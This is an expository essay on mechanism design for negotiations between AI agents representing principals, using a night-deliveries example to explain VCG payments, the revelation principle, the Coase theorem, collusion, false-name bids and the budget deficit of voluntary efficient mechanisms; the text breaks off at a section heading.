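# Mechanisms for negotiation between AI agents when deals harm others and preferences are private

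## What is the problem, and what would a good mechanism achieve?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules that lead a group to the outcome it ought to reach, even when each member knows something the others do not and uses that knowledge selfishly. It covers auctions, votes and procurement contracts. Leonid Hurwicz laid the foundations in papers of 1960 and 1972, and later shared a Nobel prize with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that prize, *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), takes as a classic test case Paul Samuelson's 1954 worry that people who have to say what a shared good is worth to them have a selfish reason to send "false signals".

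AI agents are a new kind of player in this theory. An AI agent here is a program that makes and answers offers on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose interests it serves. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, expects buildings to have many such agents, acting for owners, occupants and operators who each know things the others don't. Two agents that serve their principals well can still agree on a deal that harms someone neither of them represents, and the amount of harm is often private information too. The problem is to find negotiation rules that lead to deals that are right for everyone they affect.

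### The night deliveries

A warehouse's agent and a carrier's agent are considering moving deliveries from day to night. Compared with the current daytime deliveries, the move is worth $60 a night to the warehouse, which would have shorter queues at its dock, and $30 to the carrier, which would have empty roads. Night lorries would disturb the sleep of two residents who live beside the loading bay, a loss of $40 a night for one and $35 for the other. The firms gain $90 and the residents lose $75, so the move leaves the four of them $15 a night better off in total, but none of them knows another's figure.

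If the two agents decide alone, they will choose the night, because both firms gain. They would also choose it if the residents stood to lose 60 and 55, in which case the move would destroy value, so their deal is the right one here only by luck. The residents' loss is an externality, a gain or loss that a decision causes for others and that the deciders do not bear. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many of the AI safety literature's stories about an agent doing damage while pursuing a narrow goal are versions of this old problem, because the agent bears none of the harm it causes to people who had no part in the decision.

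Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that harm runs in both directions and that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. In his example, a confectioner's machinery disturbs a doctor next door, and silencing the machines would spare the doctor but hurt the confectioner. Similarly, banning night deliveries by lorry would save the residents 75, but the firms would lose 90.

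### Types, reports and payments

A party's type, written θᵢ for party i, is what it privately knows. In the example, each type is a single number, the party's gain from the move: 60, 30, −40 and −35.

A mechanism is a set of rules that turns the parties' messages into a decision and payments. The messages can be anything at all, including a week of emails. In the simplest mechanisms, which economists call direct, each party just reports a number that is supposed to be its type. Write r for the list of all reports, f(r) for the decision that follows from them, and pᵢ(r) for what party i pays (negative if it receives money). If vᵢ(d, θᵢ) is the value of decision d to a party of type θᵢ, here θᵢ for night and 0 for day, then the party ends up with

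uᵢ(r; θᵢ) = vᵢ(f(r), θᵢ) − pᵢ(r).

This utility is linear in money. A dollar counts the same whatever the decision and however rich the party is, so the resident who would lose 40 is exactly as well off with lorries and 40 dollars as with quiet and no payment. This assumption makes it possible to add up gains and losses across people, and to use payments to redistribute well-being without changing which decision is best. It is somewhat doubtful when sums are large relative to someone's income, since a poor resident may accept 40 for a disturbance that a rich neighbour would price at 400. The theory still relies on it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that outside this class of preferences, rules that make honesty each party's best choice whatever the others do cannot achieve much.

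### Four things to ask of a mechanism

One rule that looks fair is the reimbursement rule. Each firm reports how much it would gain from night deliveries, and each resident reports how much she would lose. If the reported gains exceed the reported losses, deliveries move to the night, each resident receives the loss she reported, and the two firms split the cost of these payments in proportion to their reported gains. With honest reports, the warehouse pays 50 and the carrier 25, which leaves them 10 and 5 ahead, and the residents neither gain nor lose.

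A mechanism is efficient if it always picks the outcome with the largest sum of gains minus losses over everyone affected:

f(θ) is the decision d that makes Σᵢ vᵢ(d, θᵢ) largest.

For the true figures, the sum is 15 at night and 0 by day. The rule must always choose the option with the larger sum, so it has to choose day deliveries if the losses are 60 and 55. Efficiency doesn't depend on who ends up with the money. Night deliveries are just as efficient with no compensation as with 75 in compensation.

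The reimbursement rule is efficient if people are honest, but it gives them no reason to be. Suppose the resident who would lose 40 reports 50. The reported losses come to 85, still under 90, so the lorries run and she receives 10 more than she loses. If her neighbour also adds 10, the reported losses come to 95 and a deal worth 15 is lost. The firms likewise have an incentive to understate their gains.

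Incentive compatibility rules such temptations out, and it comes in two strengths. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible if truthful reporting is best for each party whatever the others report:

uᵢ(θᵢ, r₋ᵢ; θᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ; θᵢ) for every type θᵢ, every alternative report rᵢ and all reports r₋ᵢ of the others.

Under such a rule the resident could learn everybody else's report and still have nothing to gain by changing her 40. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker. Honesty has to be best only on average, given shared beliefs about the others' types and given that they are truthful:

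E[uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(rᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ)], where E averages over the others' types θ₋ᵢ.

The reimbursement rule fails this test too. The most the resident can claim without blocking the deal is 55 (the firms' 90 less her neighbour's 35), but she doesn't know that. Suppose she thinks the ceiling is equally likely to be 55 or 75, and that the others are honest. Reporting her true harm of 40 earns her nothing, and reporting 54 earns her 14 for certain. If she reports 74, the deal goes through half the time and earns her 34 when it does, for an average of 17. She therefore reports 74. Because the ceiling is in fact 55, an efficient deal fails even though she made the best choice given her beliefs.

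The weakness of the Bayesian version is that its averages depend on beliefs. As Ghoroghi points out, a mechanism that makes honesty optimal under one set of beliefs may not do so under another, and the parties may share no defensible beliefs about energy prices over the decades a building refit takes to pay off.

Individual rationality means that every party expects to do at least as well by taking part as under the default outcome, which is what happens if no agreement is reached:

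E[uᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ; θᵢ)] ≥ vᵢ(default, θᵢ) for every type θᵢ.

(Ng and colleagues use a stricter form, in which the inequality holds for every combination of types instead of on average.) The condition's requirements depend on the law. If the residents have a right to quiet nights, the default is day deliveries, and the resident who would lose 40 from night deliveries will sign only if she expects to be no worse off than she is now. If the firms may drive whenever they like, the default is night deliveries. The resident is then already at −40, and the warehouse can refuse any deal that leaves it below 60.

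Finally, a mechanism is budget balanced if the payments sum to zero,

Σᵢ pᵢ(r) = 0 for every list of reports,

so that whatever the warehouse and the carrier pay in, the residents take out. No city hall tops up the pot, and there is no surplus to burn. A surplus is more of a nuisance than it sounds: the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences observes that handing it back to the participants can destroy their reasons for honesty, while throwing it away is itself a loss.

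Some of these properties are easy to get. Suppose that, under a second rule, a city official posts fixed terms: the warehouse pays 52, the carrier pays 26, one resident receives 42 and the other 36, and the lorries run at night only if all four say yes. Nobody can gain by answering falsely, nobody has to accept a loss, and the 78 paid in equals the 78 paid out. With the true figures, all four agree. But if the first resident's loss were 43 instead of 40, she would refuse, and the lorries would not run at night even though the move would still be worth 12 in total. The official doesn't know the figures and so cannot post terms that suit every case. This rule therefore gives up efficiency to keep the honesty that the reimbursement rule lacked. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, discussed later, is a negative result about whether any rule can keep all four properties at once.

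### Why these results also bind free-form haggling

Real agents negotiate by making offers, bluffing, stalling and threatening to walk out. The revelation principle shows that even the cleverest negotiation is subject to the same limits as a procedure in which agents honestly report their preferences to an official. Allan Gibbard proved a first version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson, independently extended it over the following years.

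Suppose the four parties' agents haggle, in any format, and their behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better for its principal by haggling differently while the others carry on as they are. Each agent then has a strategy, a plan for what to say and accept given its principal's true figure. A program could contain all four strategies. The principals would type in their figures, and the program would simulate the whole negotiation, including any bluffs, and carry out the result. If the resident could gain by typing 74 instead of her true figure of 40, her agent could also have gained in the original negotiation by haggling as if her loss were 74, which is impossible because the original was an equilibrium. Honest reporting to the program is therefore an equilibrium too, and it produces the same decisions and payments as the haggling did.

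So a direct and truthful mechanism can reach any outcome that haggling can reach in equilibrium. This helps prove impossibility results, because if no truthful mechanism has a certain set of properties, no negotiation protocol has them either, however long or complex it is.

Myerson (2007) gives an example of a sale in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. The seller values an object at $0 or $80 and the buyer values it at $100 or $20, each with even odds, and each trader knows only his or her own value. A mediator proposes to split the difference between the declared values. If the buyer is honest, a $0 seller expects a profit of $30 from telling the truth and $45 from claiming $80, so the seller has a reason to lie. In one equilibrium, the $0 seller claims $80 with probability 0.6, and the $100 buyer claims $20 with the same probability. A sale between these two then happens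 64% of the time. A sale between a $0 seller and a $20 buyer, or between an $80 seller and a $100 buyer, happens 40% of the time. If a mediator instead asked for the traders' values and applied these same probabilities and average prices to their answers, neither trader would have a reason to lie, and honest answers would produce the same results as the bluffing.

The principle has limits that matter for software agents. It applies only to equilibrium behaviour, so it doesn't cover agents that make mistakes or are nicer than their principals' interests require. It guarantees that a truthful equilibrium exists, but not that the parties will play it rather than a worse one. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, adds that the standard argument needs each party's message to depend only on its own type, and that the case where parties already know one another's types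 requires separate treatment. Myerson shows that confidentiality matters too, because a mechanism that is truthful when the traders report separately can stop being truthful if one of them sees the other's report first.

### Coase's claim, and what it assumes about information

A more optimistic view is that none of these mechanisms is necessary. Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crop. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, keeping the steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer up to $3 to be rid of it, and keeping it costs him the $3 he turns down. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it brings in more than $3 beyond its other costs. Coase concluded that when bargaining is costless, the legal right determines only who pays whom, and the land is put to its most valuable use whoever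 holds that right.

The night deliveries fit the pattern. If the residents hold the right to quiet, the firms can buy it for any total between 75 and 90. If the firms hold the right to drive, the residents would pay at most 75 to stop them and the firms would want at least 90, so the lorries still run at night. If the residents' losses were 60 and 55, the deliveries would move to the day whoever held the right.

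All of this assumes that people find the available deals. Coase's arithmetic treats the crop loss per steer as known, and he leaves the exact payment to the bargainers' shrewdness because he says it affects only how they divide the gains. With private information, how people bargain over the division also affects whether they reach a deal. The resident who reported 74 was trying to get a larger share, and her report prevented the deal. Farrell (1987), in *Information and the Coase Theorem*, notes that some economists regard the theorem as a tautology (people who negotiate efficiently reach efficient outcomes), and argues that it matters only if efficient negotiation is likely.

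Laboratory evidence suggests that private information harms bargaining. In *An experimental study of the effect of private information*, McKelvey and Page (2000) had pairs of people bargain with and without knowledge of each other's payoffs. Outcomes were significantly less efficient when payoffs were private, and many negotiations broke down, which Coase's theorem does not predict.

Who holds the right can then affect whether worthwhile trades happen, as well as how the money is divided. In Myerson's sale, even the best voluntary mechanism misses a mutually beneficial sale with probability 1/12. If the person who values the object at $20 or $100 owns it at the outset instead, the other person, who values it at $0 or $80, becomes the buyer. A take-it-or-leave-it price of $50 then always gives the object to the person who values it more.

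Maskin (1994), in *The Invisible Hand and Externalities*, accepts that private information can spoil a bargain but blames monopoly power rather than externalities. An apple-grower who wants more of a neighbour's bees for pollination offers less than they are worth to him, because he is the only customer, and sometimes he offers too little to get them. The same problem arises with ordinary goods when there is one buyer and one seller. With many buyers and sellers, no one can move the price by bluffing, and private contracts come close to efficiency, although if the externality affects everyone alike, the government has to stop people from free-riding on contracts that others sign. This argument seems right, but it helps little in the loading bay, where any one of the four parties can change the decision by reporting a moderately false figure. Most deals between a few agents are more like the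 loading bay than like a large market.

### Who knows how large the harm is?

If a public authority knew that the night deliveries would cause 75 of damage, it could charge the firms 75 and let them decide whether to go ahead. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. According to Ng and colleagues, it requires an authority that can price the harm fairly accurately and make the parties pay. Without such an authority, the information about the harm has to come from somewhere else, and which mechanisms can work depends on who has it.

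So far we have assumed that the residents know their own losses and can report them. Economists call this the private-values case, meaning that each party knows what every outcome is worth to it without needing anyone else's information. The designer's only problem is then to keep the reports honest. The best-known solution is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each party the net loss its report causes the others.

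Now suppose that only the carrier knows how noisy its lorries will be. It may be planning to send quiet electric lorries, which would cost the residents 20 in total, or old diesels with refrigeration units that run all night, which would cost them 75. The residents have heard neither kind, so even with perfect incentives for honesty they could only guess at their loss. This is a case of interdependent values, where one party's loss depends on information that another party holds. Only the carrier can give a useful report, and it gains by understating the noise.

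Sometimes nobody in the negotiation knows about the harm. For example, the exhaust may settle in a school playground two streets away and affect children's lungs years later. The decision f(r) depends only on the reports, so if no report varies with the harm, the decision is the same for a harm of 20 as for a harm of 2,000, and no payment rule changes that. Inviting more people sometimes solves the problem. If the two firms negotiate alone, neither knows about the 40 and the 35, but the residents do and can be invited. In the playground case, nobody who could be invited knows about the harm, so the information has to come from outside the negotiation, either by measuring the harm before the deal or by accounting for it afterward.

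## What happens when the people harmed take part and report their own costs?

Suppose the two residents join the negotiation over night deliveries, each with an agent that can report what a disturbed night costs her. The negotiation still needs payments that make honest reporting each participant's best choice. William Vickrey found such payments for auctions in 1961, but economists largely ignored his discovery for a decade, according to Ausubel and Milgrom in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea to group decisions of any kind, and the resulting mechanism is called VCG after the three men.

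### How the payments work

The reimbursement rule failed because a resident's report set the size of her own cheque. Groves's remedy is to give each party a stake in how everyone else fares. The rule still picks the decision f(r) with the largest sum of reported values, but it also pays party i the total value that the others report for that decision. Party i then ends up with

vᵢ(f(r), θᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(r), rⱼ).

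The rule, meanwhile, chooses the decision d that maximises

vᵢ(d, rᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d, rⱼ).

These expressions differ only in that the party's payoff uses its true type θᵢ, while the rule's objective uses the reported type rᵢ. If the party reports θᵢ, the rule maximises exactly what the party receives. Any other report makes the rule maximise a different expression, which can't give the party a higher payoff. This holds whether or not the others report honestly, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

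Paying everyone such sums could be very expensive. Clarke's version therefore subtracts the most that the others could have had if party i's wishes had counted for nothing. Party i's report has no influence on that amount, so subtracting it leaves the incentives alone. Written as a charge, the payment is

pᵢ(r) = max over d of Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(d, rⱼ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(r), rⱼ).

This is the net loss that party i's report causes the others. It is zero unless the report changes the decision, in which case it is positive and economists call the party pivotal. Vickrey's auction is the case of a single object. The highest bidder deprives the second-highest bidder of the object, and so pays the second-highest bid.

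In the derivation, vᵢ(d, θᵢ) is party i's value for a whole decision, which may specify what everybody gets, so party i may like or dislike what others get as well as its own share. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, confirm that VCG handles this kind of externality without extra theoretical difficulty. VCG does need private values, because otherwise a party's report would not measure how the decision affects it.

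### The bill for the night deliveries

With honest reports, the lorries run at night, and the payments follow from asking what the other three would have had without each party.

| Party | Value of night deliveries | Total for the other three at night | Pays | Ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 60 | −45 | 45 | 15 |
| Carrier | 30 | −15 | 15 | 15 |
| First resident | −40 | 55 | 0 | −40 |
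| Second resident | −35 | 50 | 0 | −35 |

Without the warehouse, the other three would keep day deliveries and lose nothing. With it, deliveries move to night and the other three lose 45 in total, so the warehouse pays 45. It would pay the same if it reported a value of 50 or 500. If it reported less than 45, deliveries would stay in the day and it would miss a net gain of 15. A warehouse that valued night deliveries at only 44 would lose 1 by reporting more than 45, because it would get them and have to pay 45.

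The first resident can stop the lorries by reporting more than 55, but she would then be pivotal and pay the 55 that the other three lose, to escape a disturbance that costs her 40. Any report below 55 gives her the same result as the truth, but she doesn't know that the threshold is 55. Jehiel and Moldovanu point out that this uncertainty gives parties a strict reason to be truthful in all but degenerate cases, since a false report can fall on the wrong side of the unknown threshold.

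### A price on the harm, but no repair

The firms now face the cost of what they do, which is all that efficiency requires. This leaves the residents no better off. They bear a loss of 75 and receive nothing, while the mechanism collects 60 from the firms.

Giving the 60 to the residents would restore the incentive to exaggerate losses that the VCG payments removed. If the official divides it in proportion to reported losses, the first resident gets 32 when she is honest. If she reports 54, the lorries still run, but the warehouse's charge rises to 59 and the carrier's to 29, so the pot grows to 88 and her share to about 53. With an equal split, her half still grows from 30 to 44. The official can safely give the money to someone who reports nothing, such as the city. The sum over everyone is then still 15, but the four parties together are 45 worse off than if they had left the deliveries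 in the daytime.

Suppose the residents' true losses are instead 60 and 55. The lorries stay in the daytime, which is efficient, and the residents are now pivotal. The first pays 35 and the second pays 30, so people who have done nothing pay 65 to be left alone. Under VCG, as in Coase's account, harm runs in both directions, and whoever gets their way pays. Anyone who thinks that residents have a right to sleep will find this hard to accept. The official could compensate the residents without weakening anyone's incentive to report honestly, as long as each person's compensation depends only on the other parties' reports. But compensation large enough to cover the residents' losses, whatever they are, costs more than the firms pay in. The next section derives this deficit.

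There is not much room for a different rule that keeps honesty dominant. A theorem of 1979 by Kevin Roberts, which Jehiel and Moldovanu discuss, covers cases with at least three possible outcomes in which a party's values for them can be any numbers at all. Adding evening deliveries as an option would give the loading bay three. Under these conditions, a rule that makes truth dominant (and doesn't decide by lottery) has to choose the decision d that maximises

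Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ(d, θᵢ) + c(d),

where the weights wᵢ and the bonuses c(d) are fixed in advance. A city could count the residents' losses double, or give daytime deliveries a head start of 20. It could not adopt a rule such as "make the largest individual loss as small as possible" and still have everybody's honesty as a dominant strategy. Roberts's condition on values requires parties to care about the whole outcome, including what others get, so the theorem bites hardest in the situations with externalities that matter here.

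### Lying together, or under two names

VCG prevents a party from gaining by lying alone, but parties who lie together can still gain. Suppose both residents report a loss of 100. The reported losses total 200 against gains of 90, so the lorries stay away at night. Neither resident is pivotal, because the other's reported loss of 100 would have blocked the move alone, so neither pays anything. Together they avoid a real loss of 75, but the four parties as a group miss out on a deal worth 15.

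The agreement is fairly stable even without a contract. If the second resident keeps reporting 100, the first gains nothing by going back to 40. But if the first does go back to 40, the second becomes pivotal and pays 50 to avoid a loss of 35.

The firms can do the same in reverse. If each reports a gain of 200, the lorries run at night and nobody pays, even when the true losses are 60 and 55. Lying becomes risky when both sides do it. If each firm reports 1,100 and each resident reports 1,000, the lorries run and each firm owes 900 for something worth at most 60 to it. That risk might deter some conspirators, but it would be a poor basis for a public decision. The 2006 article *Bidder collusion* calls collusion probably the most serious practical threat to auction revenue, and observes that people who propose new auction designs seem to give it little attention.

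One person can collude alone by registering under two names. If the first resident registers a fictitious lodger and both names report 100, neither name is pivotal, so the lorries stop and she pays nothing. She needs very little information, because two reports of a million each would achieve the same result whatever the firms stand to gain, provided nobody else is exaggerating. The warehouse can use the same method without exaggerating either report. If it registers under two names that each report its true gain of 60, the reported gains total 150, neither name is pivotal, and its bill falls from 45 to nothing.

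A combinatorial auction sells several items at once and lets people bid on bundles. When it is held on the internet, a bidder can pose as several people by opening several e-mail accounts. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2004) showed in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* that VCG is not false-name-proof, meaning that a bidder may gain by using more than one identity. For example, a bidder who values a pair of loading slots at 8 should lose to a rival who bids 10 for the pair. But if the bidder enters under two names, each offering 9 for one slot, the two names win with 18 against 10. Each name pays the rival's 10 minus the 9 bid by the other name, so the bidder gets the pair for 2.

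*The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) (a Sybil is a false identity) summarises earlier results showing that no combinatorial auction is both false-name-proof and efficient. Under some minor assumptions, a false-name-proof auction of m different goods can guarantee at most a fraction 2/(m + 1) of the achievable value in the worst case, which is two thirds for two goods and a fifth for nine. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) notes that the attack on VCG can be profitable even when each additional item is worth less to a bidder the more it already has.

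Worst cases may overstate the problem, because the bidder in the slot example had to know roughly what its rival would offer. If the rival had bid 17, the two names would have won and paid 8 each, a total of 16 for something worth 8. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) analyses bidders who have only beliefs about one another, and suggests that VCG may perform well where those beliefs lead to an equilibrium without randomised bids. This is somewhat reassuring for auctions, but less so for the loading bay, where a false name adds its weight directly to one side of a shared decision and works without any knowledge of the other reports.

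This weakness matters more when software does the negotiating, because a principal can start a second copy of an agent in seconds, while a person needs some daring and paperwork to pose as two people. The remedy has to come from outside the payment formula: each report must be tied to something scarce and checkable. One report per household on the city's address register would work for the residents, but a similar rule is harder to find for a company with forty subsidiaries.

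### Being paid not to sell

Unlike the residents, who had no wish to buy anything from the carrier, the people harmed by many deals are possible buyers, and they are hurt when a competitor wins. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, begin with Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. An estimate they cite put the upkeep of a working arsenal at over $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared that other states would get them. Ukraine agreed to disarm, and both countries paid it even though they took nothing away. In 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards dismantling and an extra $200 million, while Russia was thought to have cancelled debts of about $900 million.

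The model has one seller, one object and several buyers. Each buyer values owning the object and suffers a loss if another buyer gets it, and the size of the loss depends on which buyer that is. A buyer who refuses to take part can still suffer this loss. The seller's most profitable strategy is therefore to threaten each buyer that, if it refuses, the object will be sold to the rival it fears most.

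A version from Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey shows the effect, here with numbers added. A patent is worth 6 to a firm that wants to enter a market and nothing to the two firms already there, each of which would lose 10 if the entrant got it. The seller tells each incumbent that the patent goes to the entrant unless it pays. Each pays up to 10, the seller collects 20, and the patent stays in a drawer. If only a winner could be charged, the seller would get no more than 10. When everybody knows everybody's figures, the seller's maximum revenue is

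Σᵢ aᵢ + max{0, maxᵢ (πᵢ − hᵢ)},

where aᵢ is the worst loss that buyer i could suffer from a rival's purchase, πᵢ is what the object is worth to buyer i, and hᵢ is the total harm that buyer i's purchase would do to the others. The seller sells only if some buyer's value exceeds the harm, so the outcome is efficient among the buyers.

VCG reaches the same decision about the patent and collects nothing. If one incumbent's report were ignored, the entrant's 6 would still fall short of the other incumbent's 10, so neither incumbent is pivotal. The difference of 20 in revenue comes entirely from the seller's power to set the default outcome. The seller's scheme counts as voluntary because every buyer takes part willingly, but this guarantees buyers little when the stronger party decides what happens if they refuse.

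Private information makes the seller's scheme less efficient. Jehiel and colleagues analyze a case with two buyers, each of whom knows its own value for the object and the harm its purchase would do to the other, both drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The seller sells only to a buyer whose value is at least 3/4, compared with 1/2 if there were no externalities, and charges every buyer at least 3/8, including those with no chance of winning. Expected revenue is 107/96, or about 1.11, which is more than the object can be worth to either buyer. The seller can account only for the average harm, because a buyer's willingness to pay doesn't depend on what its purchase does to others. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who would do harm of 1 can therefore get the object, while a harmless buyer with a value of 0.7 never does.

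All the buyers would be better off if none of them took part. But if they cannot pay one another, any one of them gains by abandoning the joint refusal and buying the object for slightly less than its value. Jehiel and colleagues find that with side payments, some agreement among the buyers nearly always beats the seller's scheme. They also find that a seller who anticipates a particular agreement can design a scheme to break it, so the theory doesn't settle which side wins.

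The scheme also relies on the seller being able to commit to threats that it may not want to carry out. Without commitment, and with resale allowed, a harmful deal can go through even when all parties are fully informed. In an example from the 2005 survey, firm 1 owns a patent that it values at 6.5, and its ownership harms nobody. Firm 2 values the patent at 10.1, but if firm 2 owned it, firms 1 and 3 would each lose 1 and firm 4 would lose 2. Just before the deadline, firms 1 and 2 can gain 2.6 between them from a sale, so they trade without firms 3 and 4, which lose 3 in total. Firms 3 and 4 would pay to stop the sale, but firm 1 cannot commit to keeping the patent. If every affected firm can veto transfers, the patent again goes to the efficient owner in the model.

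### Why some bidders should stay at home

Staying away from an auction has the same effect as bidding too low to win, unless losers care who wins. Suppose the seller in the earlier example, with one entrant and two incumbents, holds a second-price auction. If all three firms attend, an incumbent can block the entrant by winning at a price of 6, but each incumbent would rather the other one paid. An incumbent that expects to pay does better by visibly staying away, because the other incumbent then has to block the entrant. So there is no equilibrium in which all three firms are certain to attend.

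Free-riding of this kind is familiar, but Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic Nonparticipation*, found a less obvious effect: a firm's mere presence can frighten a rival into bidding more. In an example with three firms, the object is worth 20 to each. If firm 1 wins, firm 2 loses 2 and firm 3 loses 8. If firm 2 wins, firm 1 loses 5 and firm 3 loses 1. If firm 3 wins, firm 1 loses 10 and firm 2 loses 3. When all three attend, firm 3 is willing to bid about 28 to keep firm 1 from winning. Firm 1 outbids it and ends up 8 worse off than if there had been no auction. If firm 1 stays away, firm 3 will bid no more than 21 against firm 2. Firm 2 wins, and firm 1 loses only 5.

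A bidder that expects to lose can have the same reason to withdraw. In the early 1990s, the French food group BSN and Italy's Agnelli family fought over the Perrier mineral-water company. BSN then proposed that Nestlé, a powerful competitor, acquire Perrier, and sold Nestlé its own minority stake. *The Economist* attributed this to BSN's head fearing the Agnellis more than Nestlé. In Jehiel and Moldovanu's interpretation, BSN expected to lose and changed who would win by withdrawing.

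Such a withdrawal works only if it is credible and public. A low bid is not enough, because a firm that is still bidding can always raise it. A firm could instead miss the deadline for a security deposit or, as BSN did, sell a stake. An organiser can prevent such withdrawals by keeping the list of bidders secret, though secrecy may have other drawbacks, according to the 2005 survey.

Jehiel and Moldovanu also apply the idea to three competing manufacturers and a patent that would lower the costs of the least efficient one. If the saving is moderate, the other two value blocking the patent more than that firm values using it, so one of them may buy it despite having no use for it. Consumers then miss out on cheaper goods, and no bid reflects their loss because they are not part of the auction. Including some of the affected parties in a mechanism can therefore benefit them at the expense of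 those left out.

Jehiel and Moldovanu show that in their model, open bargaining with side payments usually doesn't lead to a stable agreement, contrary to what Coase's argument suggests, even though everyone knows all the figures and can sign any contract. An agreement is stable if no group of parties could do better on its own when the rest respond in the way that hurts the group most. Such an agreement exists only if one buyer's value for the object is at least twice the total harm its purchase would cause, and also large compared with what the other buyers could gain by taking the object.

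VCG removes the motive for staying away. If the mechanism goes ahead without an absent party, absence has the same effect as reporting indifference between the outcomes that don't need that party's cooperation, and honest reporting is always at least as good for the party. This works only because VCG lets a party report a preference such as "anyone but firm 3", which it couldn't express through a bid in an ordinary auction.

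### A value for every outcome

That richer report is demanding. *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1999) describes a buyer's type as a list of payoffs, one for each possible winner of a single object. A standard auction reduces this list to one number. In a symmetric second-price auction, the equilibrium bid is the bidder's own value plus the average loss it would suffer if one of the others won. A firm that values the object at 10 and would lose 12 if rival A won, but nothing if rival B won, bids 16. It would pay up to 22 to keep the object from A, but only 10 to keep it from B. The bid is therefore too low against A and too high against B, and the auctioneer cannot recover the two figures from it.

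With several objects the lists become very long. Suppose a city allots ten night-time loading slots among five carriers and may leave any slot empty. A carrier that cares only about its own slots has to value 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bundles. If it also cares which competitor gets each of the others, it has to value 6¹⁰ outcomes, or about 60 million, and so does a resident who minds some carriers' lorries more than others. Nobody could value that many outcomes separately, so any real report would have to rely on a simplification, such as a fixed loss per lorry. Unless the simplification is accurate, the mechanism finds the best outcome for the reported preferences, which may not be the best for people's actual preferences.

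Restricting what people may report can also disrupt their incentives. The 2005 survey describes work by Ron Holzman and colleagues on VCG auctions without externalities, in which bidders report values only for an agreed family of bundles. With three or more bidders, sticking to the family is an equilibrium only if the family meets two conditions. If it includes a bundle, it must also include the bundle of all remaining items, and if it includes two bundles with no item in common, it must also include their union. A convenient shortlist of popular bundles would usually not meet both conditions.

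VCG requires finding the best outcome for everyone and, to set the payments, the best outcome with each party left out. With five carriers and two residents, that means up to eight searches. For bundles of goods, finding the best allocation is already NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. A program could settle for a good allocation instead, but the proof that honesty is a dominant strategy assumes that the rule maximises the sum of reported values. If an honest report leads the program to a mediocre outcome and a false one leads it to a better outcome, the party again has a reason to lie, and the lie may even help the others.

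## Why can a voluntary mechanism not be efficient, truthful and self-financing at once?

Under the VCG payments, the residents lose sleep worth 75 a night, receive nothing and cannot refuse. Suppose the law now gives each of them a right to quiet nights, so that deliveries stay in the daytime unless both residents sign. The warehouse and the carrier can also refuse night work. All four must therefore agree to night deliveries, and if any one of them refuses, deliveries stay in the daytime, which is the default outcome.

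### A bill of 105 and only 60 to pay it

Each party's VCG charge is still what the other three would get without that party, minus what they get with it. If the first resident stays out, there are now no night deliveries and the others get 0. If she signs, they get 55 (the firms' 90 minus the second resident's 35). Her charge is therefore −55, so the official pays her 55. The same calculation gives the second resident 50. The warehouse still pays 45 and the carrier 15, so the official collects 60, pays out 105 and is 45 short.

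The official has to pay 55 even to a resident who would settle for 40. Efficiency requires the lorries to run at night for any loss of hers up to 55, and a resident who would lose 54.90 signs only if she gets at least 54.90. If the official paid less to residents who report smaller losses, nobody would report a smaller loss. Everyone in that range therefore has to receive the same sum, and it has to be enough for the most reluctant of them. The warehouse's charge can't exceed 45 for the same reason, since a warehouse that gains barely more than 45 also has to be willing to pay it.

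The pattern is general. Suppose n parties must all agree to a deal, and the deal is worth S in total. Without party i the others get nothing, and with it they get S − vᵢ, so party i pays

pᵢ = 0 − (S − vᵢ) = vᵢ − S.

This leaves every party with a net gain of vᵢ − pᵢ = S, the whole surplus, because each could destroy all of it by refusing. The deal creates S only once, so the official has to fund the other (n − 1)S from elsewhere. With four parties and a surplus of 15, the subsidy is 45. A deal that needs ten parties to agree would require a subsidy of nine times the surplus.

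*Supply Chain Coordination Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, van Ryzin and Li, 2026) describes the same deficit in software that plans deliveries jointly for a retailer and its supplier. VCG runs a deficit whenever the two firms can achieve more together than apart. Auctions usually produce a surplus, because bidders compete and the others lose nothing when one of them stays away. If the retailer runs the mechanism and covers the deficit, it ends up with exactly what it would have had without coordination, and the supplier gets the entire gain. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that the retailer charge an activity fee to keep part of the gain, but the retailer doesn't know how much the supplier gains, and too high a fee drives the supplier away.

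### Forced participation does not balance the books

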